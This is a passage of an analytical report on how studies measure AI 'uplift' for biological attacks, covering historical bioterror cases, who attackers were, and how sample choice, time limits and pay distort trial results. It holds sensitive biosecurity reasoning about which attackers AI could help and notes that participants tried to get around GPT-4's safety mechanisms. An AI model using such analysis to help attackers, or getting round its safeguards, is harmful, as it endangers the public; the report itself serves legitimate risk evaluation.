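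In her account, learning to make weapons takes even longer, because experience in civilian biology only partly carries over. When the Soviet Union founded a weapons institute called Vector in the 1970s, it hired leading virologists and had experienced weapons scientists train them, but the virologists still needed about five years. American veterans told her that they took two decades to feel they understood their agents well enough. Skill with one organism also helps little with the next, so a group that switches organisms after a failure has to start learning again.

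Her other main point is about how secret programmes are organised. People pick up tacit knowledge by working side by side for months and solve problems by asking colleagues, but secret programmes discourage both. Managers divide the work so that nobody knows too much, and they promote people they trust over people who are competent. In the South African programme, she says, a dentist ran one of the facilities because he was loyal to the head of the programme.

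She has applied the same reasoning to AI. According to George Mason University's (2024) summary, she thinks AI does not remove the barrier, because new tools require new expertise to solve the problems they create. In the interview she adds that nobody can judge a tool without knowing who will use it, what they already know and what kind of team they have. In her ranking of potential attackers, novices face a learning curve that may be impossibly steep, working biologists face a shorter one, and former weapons scientists mainly have to recover skills they once had.

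### How well the cases fit

Aum's biological programme fits this account closely. The lead scientist had trained in virology but worked with bacteria, secrecy kept the cult away from legitimate suppliers, and the cult switched agents after its first failure. But Aum's chemical programme had the same leader, funding and need for secrecy, and its attacks killed people. If poor organisation had been the main obstacle, the chemical work should have failed too.

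Richard Danzig, who led the interviews with former members, thinks the difference lies in the kind of skill required. At the launch of his report, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, he said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). His explanation supports Ouagrham-Gormley's point about tacit knowledge more than her point about organisation. But this is only one comparison, and Aum's chemists may have been better suited to their task than its biologists. The chemical programme also had problems, including an accident that closed the plant months before the Tokyo attack and a failed attempt to hire Russian weapons engineers.

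The Rajneeshees and Suzuki used ordinary clinical skills, without needing a large organisation or years of weapons research, and most of their victims recovered. These cases don't refute Ouagrham-Gormley, who is writing about weapons that could kill on a large scale. The barriers she describes make it hard to cause mass casualties, but they do much less to stop a nurse or a bacteriologist who wants to make dozens or hundreds of people ill.

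The anthrax letters are the hardest case for her view that one person rarely has all the skills a programme needs. If the FBI identified the right man, a single specialist did what Aum could not, despite its money and many helpers. This would suggest that a team partly substitutes for individual expertise, and that somebody with enough experience can do without a team.

The most important question for AI is whether advice that a model could put into words would have prevented past failures. Some of Aum's mistakes look like failures of judgement rather than manual skill. For example, a competent adviser could have told the cult to take its own negative test seriously. Other problems may have come from a lack of practice, which written advice can't replace. Bleek says the causes of the failure remain somewhat ambiguous, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

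Ouagrham-Gormley's interviewer pointed out a gap in her argument. A tool can be dangerous even if it helps with only some steps, as long as it helps the few people who would succeed with it and fail without it. A tool that novices can't use well might still matter to somebody with a biology degree who is stuck on one problem. Ouagrham-Gormley agreed that even a 10% contribution would be a lot, but complained that people treat each new technology as though it changed everything at once.

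The Active Site trial tests her view of novices more directly than any historical case. It found no significant benefit from AI, which is roughly what she would have expected. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and no need for secrecy, so the trial left out the organisational problems that she considers so important. It also included no working biologists, who are in the middle of her ranking and for whom she expects a shorter learning curve.

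Biology has changed since the programmes she studied. In a set of reviews of her book, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), Lynn Eden of Stanford University asked whether the argument would hold for newer methods such as gene editing, and how anybody would know. Eden suggested finding out which tasks still depend on tacit knowledge and what determines the error rate. Uplift studies that score individual laboratory steps, such as Active Site's, are one way to collect that kind of evidence.

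### What the record leaves out

Investigators learned of many of these people because something went wrong, such as an arrest or a search prompted by a more visible crime. Carus notes that nearly all bioterrorists try to keep their use of an agent secret, often because the plan works only if the outbreak looks natural. Health investigators did not at first recognise the Oregon outbreak as deliberate, and the first official account of it appeared only in 1997. A more discreet poisoner, or one with fewer accomplices, might never have entered the record.

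Failed attacks can go unnoticed just as easily. In 1993, neighbours of one of Aum's buildings complained about a foul smell and police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the sarin attack two years later. If the cult had never used chemical weapons, its biological programme might still be unknown.

The record of attacks omits undetected poisonings and people who are still preparing, which makes attackers look less capable than they are. It also omits unnoticed failures, which makes attackers look more capable, because these failures would add attempts without adding victims. It isn't obvious which gap is larger for small attacks. A biological attack that killed thousands of people would be hard to miss, so the absence of one is among the firmer facts in this history.

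Even that fact supports only a weak conclusion, since few people have seriously tried. Carus found at least two terrorist groups that clearly wanted to kill large numbers of people with biological agents, R.I.S.E. and Aum. If each had a 50% chance of success, both would fail a quarter of the time. At the usual 5% threshold, the two failures rule out only success rates above about 78%. The evidence is weaker still because arrests in Chicago stopped R.I.S.E. before it could carry out an attack.

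The counts also depend on where researchers look. In Carus's survey, 147 of the 180 confirmed cases took place in North America, all but one of them in the United States, which may reflect the sources he could search as well as where people commit these crimes. Carus reads the 153 cases from the 1990s as a sign of growing interest, but an earlier version of his survey placed only three of 12 terrorist cases in that decade, compared with 19 of 27 in the 2001 revision. Carus (2015) reviewed the literature on older cases in *The History of Biological Weapons Use* and concluded that some supposed uses never took place and that others rest on poor evidence.

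Almost every case predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The people involved relied on books, colleagues and their own practice. The record shows roughly how far they got, but not how many of the hoaxers and blackmailers of the 1990s would have attempted a real attack if they had thought they could carry one out. Using these cases to forecast the share of attackers who are trained assumes that AI will change how well people do without changing who tries. If models encourage more untrained people to try, novices will make up a larger part of the target population than in the past, even if most still fail.

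## How closely study samples can match attackers

Better recruiting could close some of the gaps between study participants and the people in the historical record. The table compares the two groups.

| Feature | Documented attackers | Study participants | Could recruiting close the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific training | From none to decades of practice; 23 of 59 cases involved somebody with a scientific or medical background | Novices in both laboratory studies; biologists with doctorates only on written tasks | Yes |
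| Working alone or together | One person in 12 of the 21 cases of use | Mostly individuals; teams of two or three in two planning studies | Yes |
| Age | From 17 to late in a career | Adults only; average about 24 in the largest laboratory trial | Mostly, though minors are hard to recruit |
| Laboratory access through a job | Some had it | Researchers supply the laboratory, or the task needs none | Yes, by recruiting laboratory staff |
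| Skill with AI models | Unknown, since almost all cases predate ChatGPT | From little experience to professional testing | Yes, but nobody knows what level to aim for |
| Intent to harm | Present in everyone who planned an attack | Absent, as far as anyone knows | No |
| Secrecy | Hid their work from police, suppliers and sometimes their own helpers | Work openly, often under observation | No, though study rules can imitate parts of it |
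| Self-selection | Chose to attack and chose the method | Answered an advertisement and do a task that researchers chose | No |

In the Amazon study of attack planning, Gupta and colleagues set a minimum and maximum level of training for nearly every type of weapon, and spread people with different amounts of chatbot experience roughly evenly across the groups. They couldn't recruit for intent, so they gave each participant a profile of about one page describing an invented attacker's life, radicalisation and motives. In the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios, this attacker was a lone man with $7,500. Participants who read such a profile still don't have the attacker's motives.

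Attackers often choose a method that suits them, as Suzuki did when he used the bacteria he had studied for years, whereas a study gives everyone the same task. This difference is easier to overlook than the difference in intent. It means some attackers will start closer to success than a participant with the same education. But attackers don't always work within their expertise. Aum, for example, put a man who had trained in virology in charge of its work with bacteria.

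Recruitment can also screen out people with the traits of attackers. Active Site turned away anyone who refused to follow the study's rules, and OpenAI ran criminal background checks. These precautions are sensible, but they remove some of the people who most resemble the target population, and it's unclear whether that makes measured uplift larger or smaller. Studies also miss people who never reply to invitations. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people, of whom just over 2,000 registered, and ended up with 527 usable participants.

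### What each convenience sample distorts

Researchers mostly use convenience samples, made up of people they can reach, pay and allow into a laboratory. In interviews for *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the proposed reporting standard, specialists with first-hand experience of uplift studies said that researchers have to assume which traits of terrorists matter most and look for people who have them. Uplift could depend on many traits, in ways that nobody fully understands yet. A larger sample won't help if the assumptions are wrong.

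Undergraduates are the easiest participants to find. People who can spend four hours in a laboratory every weekday for a whole summer probably don't have full-time jobs, so that schedule would exclude most working nurses, technicians and physicians. Students are also practised at learning unfamiliar material, and Romero-Severson and colleagues expect them to be highly motivated and have some knowledge of AI. These qualities could raise or lower uplift, because good learners get more out of a chatbot but also more out of a textbook or a video. Hong and colleagues report that participants in both arms of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

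Company staff are convenient participants for an AI developer, but the specialists interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* warned that such staff may be more technically sophisticated than many attackers. In computer security, for example, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Meta's Llama 3 model helped people break into practice computers on a hacking-simulation service. All 62 volunteers were full-time Meta employees. Half were experts in offensive security, and the researchers counted the rest as novices, whatever their job.

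The novices completed 39 phases of the hacking challenges with the model and 32 without it, while the experts completed 6% fewer with it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the participants, who were their coworkers, may not have the skills, backgrounds and approaches of typical novice or expert attackers. This matters especially for the novices, who all had technical backgrounds and could already use a command line. A teenager who wants to learn hacking might not be able to. A biological study would have a similar problem if it treated a chemist as a typical novice in virology.

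Recruiting from one organisation creates another problem, because participants in the AI arm might pass the model's answers to colleagues in the control arm. Meta's volunteers did not interact during their sessions, and the Los Alamos researchers kept their participants apart.

Some organisations accept only people with a security clearance as participants. According to the interviews for *STREAM (ChemBio)*, these people may know far more about the subject than many attackers do. If the control arm already knows most of the answers, the model can add little. However, people with a clearance are a good match for insiders, and may be the best available sample for studying them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of threats and safeguards, treats insiders as a distinct risk because they can get around verification, authorisation and monitoring. If the FBI was right about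 the anthrax letters, the attacker was an insider.

Hired AI testers are unusual mainly in how well they use AI models. Zhang and colleagues wanted their novices to represent different kinds of threat, so they included people ranging from undergraduates in technical subjects to expert red teamers, who probe models for dangerous behaviour. Red-teaming experience helps participants in the AI arm but does little for those in the control arm, so it should increase measured uplift. The result would be too high for an attacker who uses chatbots casually, but may be about right for one who has spent months learning to use them.

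Romero-Severson and colleagues, who recruited staff from their own laboratory, think a truly representative sample is probably impossible. They would rather use studies to learn how uplift works, including which errors a model prevents, where it misleads people and how different users deal with it. For example, an early version of their experiment used a ChatGPT model with voice and video that often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. An attacker with the same equipment would presumably have received the same bad advice. That finding is more likely to apply to other people than the ten employees' success rates are.

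To learn more of this kind, they recommend recording each participant's demographic details and, where possible, recruiting a varied group, though they admit that such a group must be much larger to contain enough people of each kind. A description of how people use a model also doesn't show roughly how large the uplift is, which somebody deciding whether to release the model needs to know. Such observations also go out of date. For example, the red-button problem seemed to disappear when the team switched to o1.

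### Why the average participant may be the wrong target

Studies usually report how well participants did on average. But if many people try to make a weapon, a single success could cause a disaster, and the person who succeeds will probably be one of the most capable.

Suppose 1,000 people each have an independent 0.1% chance of success. The chance that they all fail is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or 37%, so there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. Yet researchers would conclude from any ordinary study of these people that they were incapable of it.

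A trial of the usual size can't rule out success rates of a few percent or less. Four of the 77 people in the AI arm of the Active Site trial completed the core tasks. Even if none had, the trial would have ruled out only success rates above about 4%, because at a true rate of 3.8% there is a 5% chance that all 77 fail (0.962^77 ≈ 0.05). At a rate of 4%, 1,000 attackers would produce about 40 successes. If the true rate were 0.1%, all 77 participants would fail 93% of the time, and a study would need about 3,000 people in the AI arm to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

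Uplift at such low rates is even harder to measure. If a model doubled the success rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, the chance of at least one success among 1,000 attackers would rise from 63% to 86%. A trial would need more than 23,000 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling.

The 63% figure assumes 1,000 serious attempts whose outcomes are independent. That is far more attempts than history suggests, since somebody obtained an agent in only 33 of the cases Carus confirmed. With 33 attempts, the chance of at least one success falls to 3%. Attempts may also fail for the same reason. If one step stops nearly everybody, 1,000 attempts add much less risk than the calculation implies.

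People also differ in ability. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 have a 10% chance each and the other 990 have no chance at all. The average is still 0.1%, and the chance of at least one success is 65%. A random sample of 77 has a 45% chance of including none of the ten. If a model raised their chances from 10% to 30%, the chance of at least one success would reach 97%, but a study that had missed them would find no uplift.

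In a small trial, the result can depend on a few people. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of whether Beam, an AI model, would help novices plan the reconstruction of a virus more than an existing model, Kimi K3, would. An outside provider recruited people from non-STEM backgrounds with no more than an undergraduate education. Eight of the ten people who used Kimi K3 scored zero, as did nine of the ten who used Beam, so the difference between the groups came from three people. Beam's developers noted the small sample and a significant outlier, and concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices.

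That conclusion is too strong. Even if all ten people in a group had scored zero, the result would be compatible with a true rate of non-zero scores as high as 26%. Both groups also used a model, so the trial could not measure what either model adds to the internet alone. Outliers can distort an average, but in a study of rare successes, the outlier may be the participant who most resembles a successful attacker. It would be useful to know what that person did differently.

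Zhang and colleagues report scores for the top half of performers as well as the average. This is better than reporting only the average, but it doesn't measure how much a model helps able people, because those who do best with AI may not be the same kind of people who do best without it. It would be better to measure ability before the study starts, as Hong and colleagues did with a test of nonverbal reasoning. In their control arm, people with higher scores were more likely to succeed at growing cells (odds ratio 1.95). The effect of AI did not differ detectably between high and low scorers. However, too few people finished the harder tasks for a similar analysis, so we can't tell from this trial whether AI helped the most able participants with those.

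Romero-Severson and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that the number of participants in the AI arm should be about the inverse of the probability that an attacker would stop using the AI system after a failure. For a very determined attacker with a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, that means at least 100 participants. Such an attacker would make 100 attempts on average, so the rule in effect replaces one person who tries 100 times with 100 people who try once. A study of that size would have a 63% chance of observing at least once something that happens in 1% of attempts. But it would not capture what an attacker could learn from 99 failures before the hundredth attempt.

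### Novices or trained people

If the most able attackers matter most, that seems like a reason for studies to recruit trained people. The main argument for studying novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose that one person in a million would kill millions of people if they could. Among 300 million Americans, that is 300 people. If 200,000 Americans have a doctorate in biology, the expected number among them is 0.2.

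A tiny gain for the larger group could then outweigh a large gain for the smaller one. If a model raised each novice's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points, it would add 0.03 expected successes among the 300 novices. The model would have to raise the biologists' chances by 15 percentage points to add as many among them.

One argument for studying trained participants is that attackers don't come evenly from the whole population. Physicians and microbiologists with doctorates make up well under 1% of the population, but they took part in 16 of the 59 cases where Carus could judge training. Supporters of novice studies can answer that untrained people rarely tried because they expected to fail, and that AI could change their minds.

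A trained person may be stuck on only one step, and models could probably help with that step long before they could guide a beginner through a whole laboratory procedure. If companies wait for novices to succeed before they worry, they will recognize the risk too late.

The Active Site trial gives some evidence that trained people would gain earlier. Participants in the AI arm first requested materials sooner than those in the control arm, but they asked for the right materials at a similar rate because the models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and suggested the wrong chemicals. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can judge a model's answers and ask precise questions, while novices may not recognise a mistake. A biologist might have caught some of these errors.

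Another argument for novice studies is that some experts already know how to do the work, so a model has little to add. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* makes a similar point about governments, which may get less relative uplift because they are already capable, but it adds that a modest improvement could still matter more in absolute terms when an organisation has specialist staff and advanced equipment. The small studies so far don't settle whether experts or novices gain more. In OpenAI's study, biologists gained more from GPT-4 than students did, while in Meta's, security experts seemed to gain less from Llama 3 than novices did. None of these gains was statistically significant.

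Both sides tend to compare complete beginners with people who have doctorates, but many people are in between. Suppose that three million Americans have a degree in the life sciences and that one in a million of them wants to kill on a huge scale. A model that raised those three people's chances of success by one percentage point each would produce the same 0.03 additional successes. A one-point gain for somebody with a relevant degree seems more plausible than a 15-point gain for an experienced biologist. It is also easier to detect than a 0.01-point gain for a novice, though a trial of the usual size still couldn't detect it. Yazid Sufaat, who tried to grow anthrax for al-Qaeda, had this sort of education. Neither of the laboratory studies admitted anyone with more than two weeks of relevant practice, so people with life sciences degrees seem the most useful group to recruit next.

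Studies have concentrated on novices partly because of company policies. Gupta and colleagues observe that developers' safety frameworks largely require the users in an uplift study to be non-experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends reporting uplift separately for each group of users and level of expertise. Readers could then combine the results using their own assumptions about who is likely to attack.

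Novices are also easier to compare with one another. A researcher with three years of laboratory work and a professor with 20 may both count as experts, so random assignment could easily produce unequal groups in a small study. Researchers can address this by testing each person both with and without AI, as Zhang and colleagues did with their group of ten. Meta's hacking study did this too, but everyone used the model second, so the novices may have improved through practice. Randomising the order would fix that. A laboratory study would also need two equally difficult tasks and trained people with enough time to do both.

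## Hours, days and months: the effect of time limits

Even a study with ideal participants has to end. Researchers then count anyone who hasn't finished as a failure, including people who needed only another month. Attackers have no fixed deadline, although the police may stop them, or they may run out of money or patience.

The effect of a deadline on measured uplift depends on how successes build up over time in each arm. Suppose that a share L of people would eventually complete a task if they kept going. Half of them manage it within h weeks, half of the rest within another h weeks, and so on. The share who have succeeded after t weeks is then

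S(t) = L × (1 − 2^(−t/h))

The table compares two arms on three invented tasks. In the first task, AI doubles the share who ever succeed, from 20% to 40%, and h is 8 weeks in both arms. The second is the same, except that it has so many stages that nobody can finish in the first 8 weeks. In the third, 40% of each arm eventually succeed, but AI cuts h from 16 weeks to 4.

| What AI does | Arm | 8 weeks | 16 weeks | 24 weeks | 48 weeks | Eventually |
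|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps more people succeed | Control | 10% | 15% | 18% | 20% | 20% |
| | AI | 20% | 30% | 35% | 39% | 40% |
| Helps more people succeed, on a long task | Control | 0% | 10% | 15% | 19% | 20% |
| | AI | 0% | 20% | 30% | 39% | 40% |
| Only makes people faster | Control | 12% | 20% | 26% | 35% | 40% |
| | AI | 30% | 38% | 39% | 40% | 40% |

An eight-week trial would measure an uplift of 10 percentage points on the first task and none on the long task, although the eventual uplift on both is 20 points. It would measure its largest uplift, 18 points, on the task where AI only adds speed and the eventual uplift is zero. On the first task, the deadline cuts off half of the eventual successes in each arm, which halves the difference in success rates but leaves the risk ratio at 2.

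The last column isn't the right target either, because somebody may stop an attacker early, as happened with R.I.S.E. and al-Qaeda's anthrax programme. If the police always caught attackers after 16 weeks, a model that only made people faster would still nearly double their success rate, from 20% to 38%. Extra speed alone is therefore harmless only if attackers have plenty of time.

### A few hours at a desk

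OpenAI limited its sessions to five hours so that it could supervise participants throughout for security. It lists this as a limitation, because an attacker is unlikely to face such a constraint. But only two of the 100 participants failed to finish in time. The median time was about three hours for both the experts and the students, and people with GPT-4 took as long as people without it.

This means participants had time to answer every question, but not necessarily to find good answers. Very few people scored 9 or 10 out of 10 on any task except coming up with an idea for an attack. Nobody tried out their answers, so they had no way of discovering which were wrong. An attacker who follows a bad plan finds out when it fails and can look for the mistake. Extending the session to ten hours wouldn't reproduce this if most people hand in their answers and leave after three.

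A model's refusals also hinder participants more in short sessions. OpenAI noticed that participants with the standard version of GPT-4 spent a fair amount of time trying to get around its safety mechanisms. That could use up a good part of three hours, but it would matter much less to somebody with six months.

Zhang and colleagues gave people an hour and a half for each question in four of the six written sets, and four or six hours in the other two. The limit was five hours for the coding tasks and 13 hours for the long virology task. Every 30 minutes, participants submitted their best guess and their confidence in it. They could stop early if they had made no real progress since the previous checkpoint. These submissions give a rough curve over time for each arm instead of a single final score.

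On most of the tests, scores in the AI arm rose over time while scores in the control arm hardly changed. Three of the tests asked people to pick every correct statement from a list. For these, Zhang and colleagues also counted how many changes each participant's answer needed to be correct. The AI arm was closer to the correct answer at every checkpoint, so the models helped early on.

The later averages in these curves may include only people who were still working. If so, they describe a different mix of people and questions from the earlier averages, because those who stopped early may have had easier questions or given up on hard ones.

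The control arm's scores might also have risen over months. One participant without AI wrote that the available sources were far too complex to understand. Another, on a coding task, watched an entire video course to understand one standard algorithm. A video course takes up much of a five-hour session and may earn no points, but someone with a year could easily spare the time and might benefit later. Neither arm scored any points on that coding task, so, as with the invented long task at eight weeks, we can't tell whether AI would have helped given more time or whether the task was out of reach.

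The long virology task is the exception to the general pattern. Scores in the AI arm declined slightly over time, and the control arm had the higher average throughout. But participants split the 13 hours across several tasks. They had two hours to read a published paper, then worked through six parts in order, with one hour for the first and up to two for each of the others. The AI arm did better on one part and worse on three. Zhang and colleagues also accidentally left an instruction out of the final part and had to drop three of its ten marking criteria. About 15 people took part. A small decline under these conditions is weak evidence that help from AI wears off.

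### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site's trial had 39 four-hour sessions, 156 hours in total, on weekdays over eight weeks. Participants attended 37 sessions on average. Hong and colleagues did not allow them to study the subject outside the sessions, and the devices with internet or AI access were available only in the laboratory. The rule helped keep the control arm away from chatbots at home, but it meant the 156 hours had to cover all the reading as well as the practical work. An attacker could read every evening, which would help people with or without AI, so it isn't clear which way the rule biases the uplift estimate.

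For each task, Hong and colleagues plotted the share of each arm that had succeeded by each day, using Kaplan–Meier curves, which medical researchers use to follow patients over time. When somebody drops out, the method assumes they would have done about as well as those who stayed. The main success rates count dropouts as failures, so the curves and the final rates don't match exactly.

AI made the clearest difference in how quickly participants grew human cells. Half of the AI arm had succeeded by day 31 and half of the control arm by day 45, a lead of two weeks. Hong and colleagues report a lead of about six days because they average the number of days people spent without success, up to day 53, and count anyone who never succeeded as 53. The averages are 39.3 days for the control arm and 33.3 for the AI arm. Many people in both arms never succeeded, which pulls the averages closer together.

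The six-day lead was statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 1 to 11 days), but the difference in final success rates, 69% against 55%, was just short of significant. AI users also needed fewer attempts, with a median of three instead of four. The trial ended too early to show whether AI only made people faster or also helped some who would never have succeeded alone. If the control arm was simply two weeks behind, it would have reached 69% about two weeks after the trial ended, whereas some of the gap would have remained if AI had also helped people who couldn't succeed without it.

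The warm-up task, measuring small volumes of liquid, was the easiest, and people could keep trying it until the end. Half of the AI arm succeeded within about two days, compared with three for the control arm. By the end, 82% of the AI arm and 78% of the control arm had succeeded, a difference that was not statistically significant. This hints that an early lead may have little effect on final success when people have plenty of time.

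Finishing one task early also left more time for the next, because participants could start producing the harmless virus only after they had grown cells. Half of the control arm had grown cells by day 45, when only about eight days remained. Half of the AI arm had at least 22 days left for the virus task. The extra time may be why 14 people in the AI arm finished it and only nine in the control arm did, though chance could explain a gap of that size.

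### Would more weeks have turned the lead into completions?

The AI arm was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues monitored (16 of 17 in Active Site's own summary). The one exception was the final step of the DNA task, where the control arm did better. The AI arm's lead is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps are not independent. Anybody who completes a task has also passed its earlier steps, so a few more people who get far into a task can put their arm ahead at every step.

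Three of the tasks had a milestone that everyone had to pass to finish. In the DNA task, for example, the milestone was one nearly correct assembly, while success required two perfect ones.

| Task | Control: reached milestone | Control: finished | AI: reached milestone | AI: finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 49 | 42 | 58 | 53 |
| Assembling DNA | 18 | 14 | 22 | 12 |
| Measuring RNA | 7 | 5 | 14 | 8 |

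In the DNA task, 78% of the people in the control arm who reached the milestone went on to finish, compared with 55% in the AI arm. For RNA, the figures were 71% and 57%. The groups are small enough that chance could explain the gaps. AI may also have helped some weaker participants reach the milestone, but they then got stuck where a stronger person would have carried on.

Hong and colleagues argue that people who have reached a later step may be more likely to finish eventually, and they suggest longer trials. Active Site also lists the short timeframe among the reasons so few people succeeded. The table gives this some support, since more people in the AI arm were close to finishing. In the DNA task, ten people in the AI arm had reached the milestone without finishing, compared with four in the control arm. If extra weeks had allowed half of each group to finish, the AI arm would have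 led by 17 to 16. If all of them had finished, it would have led by 22 to 18. That is still a modest lead, and these totals leave out people who hadn't yet reached the milestone.

The RNA task had the tightest deadline. For logistical reasons, Hong and colleagues did not release it until session 23, which left participants 17 sessions, or 68 hours. Twice as many people in the AI arm as in the control arm reached the milestone, as one would expect if AI mainly helps people get started. With more time, the AI arm could have turned more of its lead into completions, but the control arm could also have caught up.

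More weeks on the virus task would also have removed the disadvantage of growing cells slowly, which would have helped the control arm more.

Between the second week and the eighth, participants in the AI arm became less convinced that the models were helping them, while those in the control arm became more convinced that models would have helped. Opinions are weak evidence of actual uplift, but these are consistent with the mistakes the models made in the DNA task, which more hours with the same models might not have fixed.

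Only nine people completed all three core tasks. The average times that Hong and colleagues report imply that these nine finished roughly two to three weeks before the end. That does not suggest that many others were about to succeed when time ran out, although nine people are too few to show how completions were spread over time. A longer trial would probably have produced more completions in both arms, but there is little evidence that the gap between them would have been much wider.

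### Do longer sessions explain the larger uplift found in 2026?

Zhang and colleagues found that access to AI more than tripled novices' accuracy, whereas OpenAI, RAND and Meta had found no significant effect in 2024. One explanation is that Zhang's participants had enough time, unlike those in the earlier studies. The blog post *Novice Uplift?*, drafted with the help of several chatbots, attributes the gap less to better models than to "the generous time allowance (up to 13 hours on some tasks)".

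Only one task allowed 13 hours, and it showed no uplift. Of the 206 written questions, 168 had a limit of an hour and a half. Gains on these were large, such as a rise from 10% to 41% on a test about working with human pathogens.

The earlier studies don't fit the explanation either. Participants in RAND's exercise could each work for up to 80 hours, far longer than anyone in the 2026 study spent on a task, but RAND found no significant benefit.

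A weaker version of the claim is more plausible, because a shorter limit in the 2026 study would probably have produced a smaller gap. Scores in the AI arm rose between checkpoints, and the limit for a typical question was 90 minutes, while OpenAI's participants spent about 20 to 30 minutes on each task. But the AI arm's answers were already better at the first checkpoint on the three tests with lists of statements, so extra time can't be the whole explanation.

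Too many other things changed between the studies to say how much of the difference is due to time:

- **Models.** OpenAI tested GPT-4 without web browsing or other tools. Participants in the 2026 study could compare several newer models and use a research tool that searched the web and wrote reports.
- **Tasks.** The 2024 studies asked for written plans or procedures. Most of the 2026 questions had a fixed set of correct answers, which may suit a chatbot better.
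- **Scoring.** OpenAI's experts graded answers out of 10. On several of the 2026 tests, people had to pick exactly the right combination of statements, so the control arm scored very little and a moderate gain in points became a large ratio.
- **Participants.** Half of OpenAI's participants were trained biologists, while everybody in the 2026 study counted as a novice.

Some of the apparent jump between 2024 and 2026 also comes from how strictly the researchers tested for significance. OpenAI adjusted its tests because it was making many comparisons at once, and it notes that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant without this adjustment.

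A direct test would randomly assign both the time limit and access to AI. For example, four groups could work on the same questions, with or without AI, for either one hour or ten. The checkpoints are an easier substitute, but a person who knows the session lasts 90 minutes may work differently in the first half hour from someone given only 30 minutes.

### From weeks to years

The longest of these studies is still short compared with the historical efforts. The 156 hours in Active Site's trial are about four weeks of full-time work, or roughly a twelfth of a working year. Aum Shinrikyo ran its biological programme, with breaks, for several years.

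Counting hours probably overstates the gap in one respect, because some of an attacker's year-long effort would go into things that the trial did for participants. Participants started in a working laboratory and got DNA sequencing results back within 24 hours. An attacker might need months to reach that starting point, and might wait longer to learn whether an attempt had worked.

But extra time also brings better models. The AI arm got access to GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, about two weeks before the trial ended, and to Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before the end. Someone who started in June 2025 and worked for two years would have many more chances to try a newer model on a problem that an older one couldn't solve. Textbooks and videos improve much more slowly, so a long effort could widen the gap between the arms even if it had stopped growing with the models available at the start.

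## Pay, effort and dropping out

Extra months help only if people keep working through them. Study participants may keep working for the pay, while attackers keep working because they want the result. Researchers can't give participants an attacker's motives, but they decide how much to pay and what to pay for.

Studies usually pay participants for their time. Zhang and colleagues report that most of the people who answered their written questions were in-person staff who earned an hourly wage and nothing extra for good results. They give this as a reason to trust the control arm, because people who earn the same whether an answer is right or wrong have little reason to use a chatbot in secret.

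That person also has little reason to struggle with a hard question, because checking a guess for another half hour earns as much as rereading the same web page. It is less clear what motivated the people who did the coding tasks. The paper thanks "engineering volunteers", who may have taken part out of interest rather than for money.

Short trials for AI companies can work the same way. *STEM Uplift Trials*, an advert from the recruitment company Mercor, offers science graduates without laboratory experience $40 an hour to write protocols for 16 hours over two days.

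### What Active Site's bonus rewarded

Hong and colleagues mention a bonus "upon completion of the protocol" in the Active Site trial, which people sometimes describe as paying only by the hour. The bonus could be a reward for success, if "protocol" means the instructions for an experiment, as it does in a laboratory, or for staying until the end, if it means the plan of the study, as it does in clinical research.

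The second reading is much more likely. Mercor's *Hands-On Biology Wet Lab Assistant Study*, which recruited for the trial in 2025, offered $333.33 a week and a $1,000 "completion bonus", and gave the total as $5,000. Twelve weeks at that rate come to $4,000, so the total assumes that a participant gets the bonus. Hong and colleagues also define completing the intervention mainly by attendance, as coming to at least 35 of the 39 sessions. (Succeeding at all five tasks early counted too.)

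Active Site, then called Panoplia Laboratories, worded its bonus offer differently when it wanted to pay for results. Its advert for a separate six-week job, *Molecular Biology Technician*, also offers a $1,000 bonus, but makes it "contingent on successful completion of the tasks".

Mercor's advert gave a start date more than three weeks before the trial began, so the final pay may have been different. If the bonus rewarded attendance, a participant who came every day and failed every task earned as much as the nine people who completed the core tasks.

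### Who kept coming

The pay seems to have kept most participants attending. Of the 153 participants, 128 came to at least 35 sessions and missed almost none. The other 25 left early or missed too many sessions. Of these, 12 were in the control arm and 13 in the AI arm, so access to AI made little difference to whether people stayed in the trial.

Regular attenders did far better at growing cells, the task with enough successes to compare:

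| Attendance | Control arm: succeeded | AI arm: succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| At least 35 sessions | 40 of 64 (63%) | 51 of 64 (80%) |
| Fewer | 2 of 12 (17%) | 2 of 13 (15%) |

The AI arm led by 17 percentage points among regular attenders, which was statistically significant, and by 14 points among all participants, which just missed significance. The reweighting formula gives a rough estimate for attackers who give up more easily. If half of them quit as the 25 did, average uplift on this task would be about 8 points.

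That estimate is uncertain. The bottom row contains only 25 people, and attendance may be a result of success as well as a cause, because people who kept failing had more reason to leave. Random assignment doesn't make the rows comparable, because people's attendance after the trial began determined which row they were in.

Dropping out doesn't explain why so few people completed the core tasks. All nine who did attended regularly, and excluding the 25 participants who didn't, the success rates were still only 7.8% in the control arm and 6.3% in the AI arm.

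Attendance is also a weak measure of effort. Hong and colleagues counted a session as attended if the person was present for at least 90% of it. To gauge effort better, they used NASA's Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. The average effort rating fell from 5.7 in both arms in the first week to 5.4 in the control arm and 5.1 in the AI arm by the eighth week. Over the same period, frustration fell from 5.1 in both arms to 4.5 in the control arm and 4.1 in the AI arm.

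These differences are small compared with the variation among people (a standard deviation of about 2), so one arm probably didn't try much harder than the other. But the ratings can't show whether either arm tried as hard as it could. People judge effort by their own idea of a normal day's work, and those who had left by the eighth week no longer gave ratings.

### When paying for results improves them

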